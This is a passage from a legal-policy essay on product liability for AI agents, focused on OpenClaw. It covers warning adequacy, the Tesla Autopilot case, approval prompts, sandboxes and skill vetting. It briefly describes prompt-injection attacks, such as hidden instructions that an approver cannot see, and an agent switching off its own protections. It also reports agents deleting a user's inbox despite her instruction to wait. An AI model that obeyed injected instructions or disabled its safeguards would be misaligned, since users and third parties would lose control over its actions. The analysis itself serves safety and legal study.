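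## Deciding whether a warning was enough

A developer that should have foreseen a dangerous use may still argue that it warned people about the danger. A court then has to decide whether the warning was adequate. Even if it was, the claimant can argue that the developer should have removed the danger instead of warning about it, and American courts disagree about when that argument should succeed.

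### What makes a warning adequate

Courts look at what a warning contains, how noticeable it is, when it appears and whether it is likely to reach the people who need it. The details differ by state. Florida's rules are a convenient example, because a federal judge there had to apply them to a car that partly drives itself. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) lists five things to weigh:

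- how dangerous the product is
- the form in which people use it
- the intensity and form of the warnings
- the burden of requiring warnings
- how likely a warning is to reach the people who will foreseeably use the product

A warning also has to state the harm. In Florida, a message that only tells people how to use a product is an instruction, and the supplier must also say what could happen if they don't follow it. By that standard, "don't share this agent with people you don't trust" is an instruction, while "anyone who can message this agent can make it send them your files" is a warning.

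OpenClaw's security page opens with a boxed notice that the software is not a "hostile multi-tenant security boundary", a phrase that would mean little to most people outside the software industry. Much further down, the page explains in plain English that the assistant can run any command and send messages to anyone, and that people may try to trick it. The second passage is the better warning, but a court might doubt that a typical user would read that far.

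Placement can make a well-written warning inadequate. In one case the Florida court cited, a manufacturer put the warning on a two-person vehicle where only the driver could easily see it, and the judge let a jury decide whether that was adequate for the passenger.

Timing is a particular problem for agents, because a user may install one in March and give it access to a bank account in June. OpenClaw's `openclaw security audit` command checks the current settings and warns about risky ones. It can catch a danger that did not exist at installation, but people have to know to run it. An approval prompt is much better timed, since it appears just before the action.

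Suppliers don't have to warn about dangers that are obvious or that the user already knows about. Courts judge obviousness by what a reasonable person would see, and knowledge by what the particular user knew. Nearly everyone knows that AI makes mistakes, but far fewer people have heard of prompt injection, so a supplier would struggle to argue that it is an obvious danger.

If the user never read the warning, a claim about its wording normally fails, because better wording would have made no difference. Florida makes an exception when the supplier is to blame for the user not reading it, for example because the warning was too hard to find. Someone who installed OpenClaw by following a video and never opened the documentation would therefore do better to argue about where the warnings were placed than about what they said.

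### People a repository notice does not reach

A customer who rents a hosted agent from a packager may never see a warning posted in the author's repository. Comment i to section 2 of the *Restatement (Third)* sets no fixed rule for when a supplier may rely on an intermediary to warn users. The test is whether that reliance was reasonable, given how serious the risk is, how likely the intermediary is to pass the warning on, and whether the supplier could practically have warned users directly.

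The second of these would count against an author if the packager advertised the agent as needing no technical skill, because repeating the author's warnings would undermine the advertisement. On the third, the author could put a notice in the software itself, but the packager could remove it. It might be fair to require the author to warn packagers clearly and build the important notices into the program, and to hold a packager responsible for removing them. No court seems to have decided this for an open-source agent.

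A warning to the user can protect a third party only by changing what the user does. A client whose invoice goes to a stranger, for example, has never heard of the repository and could not have acted on the warning anyway. Florida courts accept claims from third parties over a failure to warn the user. In *Lopez v. Southern Coatings* (1991), a woman sued a paint manufacturer for failing to warn the painters at her workplace that mixing its paint could harm people nearby.

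Users also have less reason to follow a warning when someone else will bear the loss. If an agent damages a client's records rather than the user's own photographs, much of the harm falls on the client. A developer should therefore expect warnings to work less well for risks to third parties, even if every user reads them.

### When the user ignores a clear warning

Comment j to section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965) lets a seller assume that its warning "will be read and heeded". A product with such a warning is not defective if it is safe when people follow the warning. *Hood v. Ryobi* (1999) illustrates this view.

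Tommy Hood bought a Ryobi mitre saw in Maryland for home repairs. The next day, he took off the blade guards because they stopped him from cutting all the way through a thick piece of wood. About twenty minutes later, the blade flew off the saw, partly amputated his thumb and cut his leg. The manual and several labels on the saw told users not to use it without the guards, and one label warned of serious injury.

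Hood had read most of this. He argued that he thought the guards were there to keep fingers and clothing away from the blade. Nobody had told him that the blade could come off without them, although Ryobi knew of an earlier such accident. A federal appeals court ruled for Ryobi. It said that a manufacturer does not have to list every way an accident could happen, and that people may be less likely to read a longer label at all. It also said that Ryobi had no duty to design the saw for people who would ignore a clear warning.

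The *Restatement (Third)* rejects comment j's presumption. Under its comment l to section 2, a supplier that can reasonably design a risk out of a product must generally do so if a warning would leave a significant part of the risk in place. A warning may not reach people, or they may be inattentive or see little reason to comply. If no reasonable safer design exists, an adequate warning is normally enough.

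*Uniroyal Goodrich v. Martinez* (1998) shows why. Roberto Martinez, a mechanic in Texas, was fitting a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch rim when the tyre exploded and injured him. A prominent label on the tyre prohibited this and showed a worker being thrown into the air. Goodrich relied on comment j to argue that a product with such a clear warning could not be defective.

Martinez had just taken a 16-inch tyre off that rim, so he believed the rim was 16 inches too. His experts testified that a stronger bead (the wire-reinforced edge that grips the rim) would have prevented the explosion, and competitors were already using one. The Supreme Court of Texas upheld the finding that the design was defective, over a dissent. A jury could consider the warning when deciding whether the tyre was reasonably safe, but it did not settle the question.

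Martinez made a mistake about the rim, whereas Hood decided to take a risk. No label could help Martinez while he thought he was obeying it. Martinez's case seems to me the better guide for agents, because a user may approve a deletion after misunderstanding which folder the agent means.

The two decisions are also easier to reconcile than the two Restatements. Ryobi fitted a guard that Hood removed, while Goodrich left out a stronger part it could have used. A user who turns off an agent's sandbox against clear advice resembles Hood. But OpenClaw's documentation describes sandboxing as optional, so a user who doesn't change the settings hasn't removed a safeguard and is closer to Martinez.

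Comment j's assumption can also help claimants. Many states presume that the user would have followed an adequate warning, so the claimant does not have to prove it.

European law is closer to comment l. According to the recitals of the new Product Liability Directive, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible.

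### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The most useful recent case on warnings and automation arose from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road with Autopilot on. Autopilot combined cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, with steering that keeps the car in its lane. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured.

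#### The manual, the road and the driver

The owner's manual limited Autopilot's steering to highways and limited-access roads, and required a fully attentive driver. It told drivers not to use the feature on city streets or where pedestrians or cyclists might be present, and never to depend on it to choose a path. It also warned of serious injury or death.

Card Sound Road was a two-lane rural road, mostly unlit, where pedestrians were common and cars often stopped at the side. The software still let McGee turn on Autopilot there. It limited the cruise control to 45 miles per hour on such roads, but he pressed the accelerator and was doing 62.

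In about three months of owning the car, McGee had accumulated 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot locked him out for inattentive driving. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and turning Autopilot on again. Tesla recorded this behaviour but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

The driver had never read the manual, which was available on the car's touchscreen. He knew that the car was not self-driving and that he was responsible for it. But he also testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes, and that he expected it to stop for a parked car.

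#### The claims about design and warnings

Benavides's estate and Angulo made three main claims about the design:

- Tesla could have restricted Autopilot to the roads it was meant for.
- The system did too little to make sure that drivers were paying attention.
- The car detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but neither sounded an alarm nor braked. (The parties disputed whether pressing the accelerator had turned off the automatic braking.)

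They also claimed that the warnings were inadequate because Tesla had not made it clear enough that Autopilot was unfinished "beta" software, the manual was hard to reach on the touchscreen, and the alerts did not keep drivers attentive.

In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom let the design and warning claims go to trial. Tesla had argued that everybody knows it is dangerous to drive without looking at the road. She replied that the question was instead whether people would realise they could not rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and that reasonable people could disagree about that.

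Tesla's publicity counted against it here. Tesla had stated in a commercial that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", and Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had called cars on Autopilot safer than human drivers. There was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial or heard Musk's statements, but this did not matter because obviousness is judged from the ordinary consumer's standpoint. Tesla had also commissioned a survey in Germany, in which 47 of 675 drivers, or about 7 percent, thought the car could drive itself.

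The judge treated the dashboard messages as instructions, because they told drivers to hold the wheel without explaining what might happen if they didn't. The manual did explain this, and its wording appeared clear. But Mary Cummings, one of the claimants' experts, testified that the manual's warnings were hard to reach, so a jury had to decide whether Tesla was to blame for McGee's failure to read them.

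Judge Bloom rejected a claim that the car had a manufacturing defect. The claimants had suggested that mistakes in developing AI software might count as one, but they had no evidence that McGee's car differed from the design Tesla intended. Someone harmed by an AI agent's strange decision would probably face the same objection.

#### The verdict

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee 67 percent. McGee had already settled and was not a defendant, so Tesla owed only its own share of the compensatory damages (The Express Tribune, *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash*, 2025). It also owed punitive damages.

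| | Full amount | Tesla's share |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Compensation for Benavides's estate | about $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | about $329 million | about $243 million |

Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) infers that the jury agreed with the claims about unsuitable roads and inattentive drivers. That is plausible, but in a later motion Tesla treats the verdict as not showing which theory the jury accepted. The case therefore can't show that a jury found the warnings inadequate. The jurors had also heard suggestions that Tesla deleted data from the crash, which may have influenced the punitive award.

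#### Tesla's case against the verdict

Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict, or at least to order a new trial or reduce the damages. It argued that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that a manufacturer should not have to pay for a driver who overrode the cruise control and stopped watching the road. It added that punishing companies for optional safety features will discourage them from offering any.

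Tesla's best argument about the warnings is that a printed manual in the car would probably have made no difference, because McGee had never read the paper manuals for his other cars either. This is a good answer to the complaint about the touchscreen, but it does not address the claim that the alerts on the road were inadequate.

Tesla also counts one audible alert and four visual warnings in the 75 seconds before the crash. According to the court's order, however, McGee received an alert about 66 seconds before impact that the cruise control would not brake. The order records only one later alert, 1.65 seconds before impact, when Autopilot shut itself off. If both accounts are right, nearly all the warnings came in the first nine seconds of those 75. At 62 miles per hour, McGee was about 150 feet from the point of impact when the last one came.

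The design claims have a causation problem too. The claimants' experts conceded that keeping Autopilot off Card Sound Road would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have been distracted by his phone in any car. Judge Bloom answered that a crash can have more than one substantial cause. Cummings thought that a stricter lockout, which Tesla introduced in a later recall, would probably have suspended McGee from using Autopilot that day, and so enforced the limit that the manual only described.

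#### Later rulings and the appeal

In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to set the verdict aside. She wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

In July, several organisations filed briefs supporting Tesla. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending and opposes any duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment.

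Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to reverse the verdict or, failing that, to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. The cut would help Tesla only if the court multiplied Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensatory damages, which would give about $128 million. Three times the full $129 million is about $387 million, more than the $200 million in punitive damages that the jury awarded.

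### How a car differs from free software

*Benavides* is tempting to apply to agents because the pattern is so similar. The developer stated a limit, the software let people ignore it, and somebody who had never seen the manual was hurt. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that this was the first such Autopilot case in which the victim was a third party. Some of the differences favour the author of a free agent, and others don't:

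- Tesla sold the car. Whether someone who gives software away owes the same duties is a separate and harder question.
- Tesla made the car, the software and the screen, so it controlled every warning. With an agent, a packager may control the screen and a model provider controls the model.
- Tesla had a record of McGee's strikeouts. OpenClaw stores its transcripts on the user's machine, so its author would not normally know that a particular user kept ignoring warnings.
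- The crash killed someone. An agent more often causes financial loss or loss of data, for which courts are less willing to award damages in tort.
- Every driver learns to watch the road, and the law requires it. People use agents partly so that they don't have to watch, and no licence or training teaches them when they should. It is therefore harder for an agent's author to argue that the danger was obvious.

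There was also far more evidence about accidents with Autopilot. *Autopilot System Driver Controls*, by the American road safety regulator NHTSA, reports 467 crashes and 14 deaths in an investigation covering about two million Teslas. Those numbers do not give the crash rate per mile or prove that Autopilot caused each crash, but they helped put Tesla on notice. Nobody has published a comparable count for OpenClaw.

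### Whether people follow warnings

The legal disagreement about warnings is partly about how people behave when warned, and researchers have measured some of this behaviour. Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013), the best large study of computer warnings, recorded how people responded to more than 25 million warnings about websites in Chrome and Firefox.

| Warning | Firefox users who continued | Chrome users who continued |
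|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Fake website designed to steal passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Problem with the site's security certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people turned back when their browser warned that a site was malicious. Far fewer heeded certificate warnings, especially in Chrome. The two browsers had different users and different warning screens, so it is unclear from the study how much of the gap between them came from the design. Still, a supplier can't assume that all warnings work equally well.

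People are also more likely to heed a warning if they must respond to it before continuing. In *You've Been Warned*, Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008) sent simulated phishing emails to 60 people in a laboratory. When the browser interrupted them with a warning, 79 percent of participants heeded it. Only one participant heeded a passive warning, which let them continue without responding.

Permission requests are closer to what an agent's user sees. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, studied the screens that listed what a phone app could access. Only 17 percent of participants paid attention to the permissions while installing an app, and in an online survey of 308 Android users, 3 percent answered all three comprehension questions correctly. The screens appeared when people had already decided to install the app and wanted to finish.

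Warnings become less effective with repetition. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) followed people for three weeks as they installed apps and saw permission warnings. Participants complied less and less over that time, though the decline was smaller when the warning's appearance kept changing.

None of these studies involved an AI agent, and several are more than ten years old. But they support the concern in comment l about inattentive users. They also give some support to Ryobi's side, because a clear, rare warning about a serious danger stopped most people.

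### Approval prompts in coding agents

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks by default before it runs most commands or changes files. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), the company reported that users approve 93 percent of these prompts. It also described the problem of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. It did not break the figure down by how dangerous the actions were.

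A high approval rate does not by itself prove that people approve carelessly. Most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless, so a careful user would approve most of it too. Let q be the share of prompts that concern a dangerous action, d the share of dangerous actions that users refuse, and r the share of harmless actions that they refuse. Then

approval rate = (1 − q)(1 − r) + q(1 − d)

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is for a dangerous action. Users who catch every dangerous action and users who catch none will have approval rates only 0.1 percentage points apart, if they treat harmless actions the same way. To find out whether prompts protect anybody, researchers would need to know what share of dangerous actions users catch, which they can't work out from the 93 percent approval rate.

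*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study of millions of interactions with its agents, also measured how often people stop using approval prompts altogether. New users of Claude Code had every action approved automatically in about 20 percent of sessions. Among people who had used it for around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent.

The same study found that experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users, so the finding may not mean that experience makes people complacent. Anthropic attributes the interruptions to experienced users watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong, instead of checking each step. That may be reasonable for code, because a programmer can usually restore the previous version, but it is a worse way to supervise an agent that sends email.

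It is unclear how much of this applies to OpenClaw. Claude Code's users mostly write software, often in front of a screen, and many can read the command they are approving. OpenClaw's users include people with no programming experience who talk to the agent from their phones. They might approve more requests because they can't judge the command, or fewer because the requests alarm them. People who use an agent hundreds of times are also a self-selected group, so a new user won't necessarily end up behaving as they do.

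According to its documentation, OpenClaw runs commands without approval prompts by default. If so, many of its users have never had a prompt to accept or switch off, and a low rate of prompts would reflect the project's choice more than the users'.

The closest evidence on OpenClaw itself comes from Ma and colleagues, who found that Reddit users discussed when the agent had to ask, along with its cost and access, more than the overall frequency of those subjects would predict. When people described how they supervised the agent, their values were mostly unmet across all six groups of values in the study. This suggests that supervision was a common source of frustration, but the study did not measure how often anyone approved or refused an action.

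The Anthropic figures have been public since early 2026. Even without equivalent figures for OpenClaw, a developer who relies on approval prompts would therefore find it hard to argue that nobody could have expected users to approve almost everything or turn the prompts off. A claimant would still have to show that a better safeguard was available and would have prevented the harm.

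## Deciding whether a safer design was available

A claimant who loses on the warnings may still win on the design, by showing that the developers could have made a safer agent at a reasonable cost. Under section 2(b) of the *Restatement (Third)*, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. The claimant has to answer four questions:

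1. What exactly should the developer have done differently?
2. Could the developer have done it when it released the version that caused the harm?
3. Would the change have prevented this particular harm, or made it smaller?
4. What would the change have cost, including lost usefulness and any new dangers?

The claimant doesn't have to build a working example of the safer design. An expert's explanation can be enough, though a rival product that already uses the design is better evidence.

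The claim in *Linegar v. Armour of America* (1990) failed on the fourth question. A Missouri state trooper died when a bullet entered his side, which his bulletproof vest left uncovered. Although vests that wrapped around the body were on the market, a federal appeals court ruled for the manufacturer because less coverage made the vest more comfortable and anyone could see which parts of the body it left bare. An agent's author could argue that users likewise accept less safety in return for a more capable assistant. But unlike the gap in a vest, a missing approval prompt isn't visible.

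### OpenClaw's defaults and the reason for them

According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, as it stood in November 2026, two settings govern commands on the user's own machine. By default, `security` is `full`, so a command doesn't have to be on an approved list, and `ask` is `off`, so the agent doesn't ask for approval before running it. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* confirms these defaults and adds that the sandbox is off unless the user switches it on.

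The project explains that the agent serves one trusted person, and its security documentation calls the missing prompts "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself". This is a fair answer to the complaint that the owner can make the agent run any command, since owners can already do that on their own computers. It is a weaker answer to prompt injection and mistakes by the model. The same documentation warns that web pages and emails can carry hostile instructions even if only the owner can message the agent, and it advises users to assume that the model can be manipulated.

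TechSpot pointed out that sandboxing "remains off by default" in version 2.0, which also let several people share a live agent session. It also credited the release with security improvements, such as keeping passwords out of the chat history. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) had criticised this class of agents as "insecure by default" because they combine untrusted input, independent action, add-ons and privileged access in one loop. The paper proposes design principles but doesn't test them.

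According to its April release notes for version 2026.4.2, OpenClaw made "YOLO mode", its name for running commands without prompts, the default on the user's machine. That change may explain why the project's trust page described a stricter default than the documentation did. The deleted inbox and the other February incidents happened before the change, so an expert would have to check what the versions in use then did.

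### Turning the sandbox on by default

With OpenClaw's sandbox on, the gateway stays on the user's machine but commands run in a container, a closed environment with its own files. According to OpenClaw's *Configuration — agent sandboxing*, the standard container has no network access, its system files are read-only, and its commands run without administrator rights. A claimant can therefore point to an alternative design that the developers had already written but left switched off.

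Other free projects included a sandbox. VentureBeat reports that NanoClaw, which Gavriel Cohen released on 31 January 2026 in response to agents without sandboxes, gained more than 7,000 GitHub stars in just over a week. Its release suggests that even a small project could include a sandbox by then, but it doesn't show that NanoClaw can do everything OpenClaw does.

The main drawback of running an agent in a container is that the agent becomes less useful. The standard container would have stopped the Scientific American reporter's agent from downloading the software it needed to transcribe his voice memos. A user can allow network access, but that reopens a route for stolen data to leave.

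*Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026) measured how a set of defences that included sandbox checks affected an agent's performance. The defences reduced the average share of legitimate tasks it completed from 93 percent to 89 percent and made delays slightly longer. That is a modest loss, but someone who gives an agent ten tasks a day would see an extra failure every two or three days. The experiment tested the defences together, so it doesn't show the effect of the sandbox alone.

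OpenClaw says its sandbox is not a perfect boundary but "materially limits filesystem and process access". The sandbox protects the computer much better than it protects online accounts. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) warns that a sandboxed agent can still misuse anything it is allowed to access. Running the agent in a container would not have saved the stranger's place on the gym waiting list, because the agent cancelled the place through the gym's own booking service.

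Keeping passwords outside the sandbox helps prevent their theft. Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation, from its account of how it contains its own agents, that credentials can't be stolen from a sandbox they never entered. But an agent that can ask another program to send email on its behalf can still send the wrong email.

### Asking only before irreversible actions

Under this design, the program checks each action before running it. It can read a file or draft an email without asking, but it needs the user's approval to delete, pay or send anything. The check has to be in the program's code. In the deleted inbox case, the user had told the agent to wait, but she said the instruction disappeared when the program shortened the conversation. An approval prompt enforced by code would still have appeared.

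OpenClaw has most of the parts of a safer design. Its "cautious" preset, which a user can apply with one command, runs commands from an approved list and asks about the rest. If nobody can answer, it refuses. In its "auto" mode, a reviewer handles unlisted commands by allowing them once, refusing them or passing them to a human. But these modes mostly sort commands by whether they are on a list, which is only a rough guide to whether the user can undo them.

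Claude Code comes closer to the proposal. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a manual mode that requires the user's approval for most edits, commands and network connections, and an auto mode in which a second model reviews actions instead. A few actions need approval in every mode, even the one that bypasses other permission checks, although users can turn off the prompt for dangerous delete commands in that mode.

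*Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026) tested an approval layer for OpenClaw against 47 attack scenarios. The agent resisted between 17 and 83 percent of them without the layer, depending on the model, and the best result with it was 91.5 percent. Every configuration did worst against attempts to escape from a sandbox, stopping fewer than a third. The study did not test the layer with real people approving the actions, and people approve nearly everything when prompts are frequent. Asking only about irreversible actions should reduce this problem by making prompts rare, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

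Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues tested two commercial agents for IBM Research in 2025 and described another weakness in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026). With one of the agents, an attacker could hide instructions from the person giving approval while the agent could still read them. When the researchers later asked that agent's developers about their safeguards, the developers replied that a user who assigned a task to the agent was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". Such consent is a poor defence to a design claim if the user could not see the action.

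Requiring approval still has two problems, even without an attacker. A script can delete files without the word "delete" appearing in the command, and OpenClaw acknowledges that its approvals don't model everything a script might load. Approval also defeats some of the purpose of an agent that works overnight, because a job that needs approval has to wait until the user is awake.

### Narrowing permissions to the task

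An agent that only suggests which emails to delete needs permission to read the inbox, but not to delete anything. If the agent had lacked permission to delete, the user's mail would have been safe whatever happened to her instruction. Similarly, an agent that answers messages doesn't need access to the command line.

OpenClaw tried a version of this in early March. According to the release notes for version 2026.3.2, new local installations started with a "messaging" profile and without broad coding and system tools. *When OpenClaw Learned to Say 'No'* (2026), an article on the community site CoClaw, collects posts from users who felt that their agent had turned into a chatbot, including one who reported that their agent could no longer read a file in its own workspace. CoClaw sampled only a few days of public threads, so the article is evidence that some users were annoyed, but not of how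 many.

A later OpenClaw code change made "coding" the default profile for new local installations and restored the file and command tools. This is strong evidence for both sides of a design case. The project had already shipped the safer default, so it can't easily claim that one was impossible. But it can argue that people found the agent much less useful without these tools, or even that an agent without them is a different product.

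Under Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant can't use a safety improvement made after an accident to prove that the earlier design was defective, but may use it to prove that the improvement was feasible if the defendant disputes that. The rule doesn't apply to the March default if the claimant was hurt in April, because the default came before the accident.

Narrow permissions also have to be simple enough for people to set correctly. Eykholt and colleagues examined OpenClaw's code as of February 2026 and found permission rules at several levels (the whole installation, an agent, a session and a tool), with complicated rules about which one takes precedence. They concluded from the design, without counting actual mistakes, that this makes the policies hard to understand and raises the risk of misconfiguration. An automatic audit may miss such a mistake, because the policy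 works as written, even though the user meant something else.

Some evidence suggests they are right. OpenClaw's audit command checks whether users have filled in the sandbox settings but left the sandbox off. Even the guide for non-technical users mentioned above says that commands with no configured location automatically run in the sandbox when a suitable runtime is present, but according to the project's documentation, they run on the user's machine if sandbox mode is off.

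A better alternative design would therefore offer a few ready-made choices, such as "read my email" or "read and send", instead of more settings. Eykholt and colleagues similarly ask researchers for prebuilt sandboxes that don't require security expertise.

### Vetting skills before people install them

ClawHub, the project's directory of skills, could refuse to list a skill until a person or a program has checked it. Software can do this cheaply but not very well. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) studied the directory as it grew from 33,399 skills in March to 65,175 in June. Three scanners check the skills. One uses a language model, one uses static analysis to look for suspicious patterns in the code and text, and the third, VirusTotal, combines results from outside security companies. The scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills they had all checked.

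To find out which scanner was right, two people with software experience labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then resolved their disagreements. The sample came from 276 skills whose files exactly matched an archived copy, and the rates below refer to that group.

| Scanner | Share of concerning skills it flagged (sensitivity) | Share of its flags that were right (precision) | Share of acceptable skills it passed (specificity) |
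|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% | 67.40% | 81.28% |
| Static analysis | 21.67% | 74.84% | 95.38% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 50.74% | 84.54% |

Using all three scanners doesn't help much. The reviewers found a concern in about 24 percent of the skills that no scanner had flagged. Based on these rates, a directory that blocked every skill flagged by any scanner would stop about 65 percent of the concerning ones, barely more than the language model alone, and about 31 percent of the acceptable ones.

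Reviewers marked a skill if it raised a definite concern that deserved a human look. That is a much lower standard than finding the skill malicious, so these numbers don't mean that a quarter of unflagged skills are malicious. The 276 skills also may not represent the whole directory, and Xiong and Zhang don't claim that they do.

Human review would take more work. If checking a skill took 15 minutes (an invented figure), checking all 65,175 would take about 16,300 hours, or eight people working for a year. But the most popular tenth of skills received 47 percent of downloads, and at that rate one person could check those in less than a year. That would have been a lot to ask of Steinberger alone in January. A foundation with paid staff could probably manage it, though it would also need to check new versions.

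Since version 2026.3.31, OpenClaw has by default blocked the installation of plugins, and of the extra software that some skills install, if a scan finds critically dangerous code or fails to finish. The user can override the block with an option labelled dangerous. This puts the burden on the person who wants to take the risk, but the block doesn't stop dangerous code that the scan misses.

### Forcing updates

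A safer default in a new release does not protect people who still run the old one. In February 2026 OpenClaw added an automatic updater but left it off by default. Turning it on for everyone would deliver security fixes to users who never look for them, including many whose exposed, outdated installations appeared in the internet scans.

Updates can also break things. Version 2.0 moved users' stored sessions into a new database, and Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* advised making a verified backup first. Users who went back to an older version would need a special procedure to restore old transcripts and would not see newer sessions. The next month, OpenClaw's *v2026.9.1* (2026) announced that updates would preserve more of a working setup and stop before a known problem prevented a restart. A business that depends on its agent has good reason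 to test each release before installing it.

A forced update also installs any other changes the developers make. Someone who had never touched the approval settings and updated automatically in April could have received the no-prompt default without asking for it. A more defensible design would install security fixes automatically, leave new features optional, and never loosen a protection without the user's agreement. The developers would then have to maintain separate fixes for older versions, which is a lot of work for a project that releases so often.

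### Working out whether a safeguard is worth its cost

Most safeguards prevent only some of the expected loss, so Learned Hand's formula needs one more term. A change is worth making if

B < e × P × L

where B is its yearly burden, e the share of harms it prevents, P the yearly chance of harm without it, and L the size of the loss.

Suppose a user has a 2 percent chance each year of losing $5,000 through an agent's mistake, an expected loss of $100 a year. Each approval prompt takes five seconds, and the user's time is worth $30 an hour. One design asks for approval of five actions a day, while another asks only about the one of those five that the user couldn't undo.

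| | Five prompts a day | One prompt a day |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent in a year | 2.5 hours | 0.5 hours |
| Yearly burden (B) | $76 | $15 |
| Share of harms prevented (e) | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Yearly saving (e × P × L) | $50 | $40 |
| Worth making? | No | Yes |

The four extra prompts cost $61 and save only $10. On these numbers, a claimant would win by arguing for a prompt before irreversible actions, but not by arguing for one before every action. The result depends heavily on P, the chance of harm, which nobody has measured for OpenClaw. If P were above about 3 percent, five prompts a day would be worth having too.

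The same method works for a sandbox, where the burden is mostly failed tasks. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* reports a four-point drop in completed tasks. If a user runs five tasks a day and spends two minutes dealing with each extra failure, the burden is about $73 a year, so the paper's defences would have to prevent nearly three quarters of the expected loss to be worth it. For a user whose agent can reach a company's customer records, L is far larger and the sandbox is easily worth the burden.

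L has to include losses to third parties. Suppose $4,000 of the $5,000 loss would fall on the user's client. The single daily prompt then saves the user only $8 a year but takes $15 worth of time, so a selfish user would turn it off even though it is worth having overall. This is one reason not to leave the choice of safeguards entirely to users.

### Whether safeguards matter if users can remove them

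OpenClaw's code is open, so anyone can delete the approval prompt or switch off the sandbox. One could therefore object that a safer design would only inconvenience people before they removed it.

But a safeguard can be worth having even if many people remove it. Suppose a share r of users do. They get no protection, but they also stop paying the cost, so the average net benefit becomes

(1 − r) × (e × P × L − B)

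If the safeguard was worth its burden before, this is still positive unless everybody removes it. In the example above, if half of users turned off the single daily prompt, the average burden would fall to about $8 and the average saving to $20. (This leaves out the developers' own work, which costs the same however many people benefit, and it assumes that the people who remove the prompt face the same risks as everyone else.)

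Defaults matter most to people who would not know what to change, such as a beginner who may not know that the sandbox exists. An expert who wants an unrestricted agent can get one with a single command. The March backlash suggests, though, that many people will look up how to undo a default that is too restrictive.

The objection is much stronger against a claim that the author should have made a safeguard impossible to remove, because nobody can do that with code that anyone may edit. But a claimant whose copy never had the safeguard switched on doesn't need to make that claim.

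The agent itself may also be able to remove a safeguard. Eykholt and colleagues point out that OpenClaw usually runs with its user's privileges and, outside a sandbox, can access its own code and settings. A prompt injection could in theory make it switch off its protections. So a claimant can reasonably ask for a safeguard that the agent can't change, even if the user can.

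## Deciding whether the author of free software can be held liable

Proving that a safer design existed helps a claimant only if product liability law applies to the defendant. In the United States, that law applies only to products, and only to defendants in the business of supplying them. The author of a free AI agent can argue that the agent is not a product and that they are not in the business of supplying it. If either argument succeeds, the claimant can still sue for negligence. In the European Union, a new law counts software as a product but exempts some free software.

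### Whether software is a product in the United States

Section 19 of the *Restatement (Third)* defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, count if their distribution and use are sufficiently similar to those of tangible property. Software isn't tangible, so claimants have to argue that it is similar enough.

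The best-known ruling on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. The defendants argued that the app was a service, so product liability could not apply.

On 21 May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the claims proceed. She distinguished between the app and the words in it. Courts generally don't treat ideas as products, which is why a woman lost a product liability claim over a video game that she said had inspired a player to stab her son. But Garcia also complained that the app did not check users' ages and gave them no way to exclude indecent content. Judge Conway held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from design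 choices like these.

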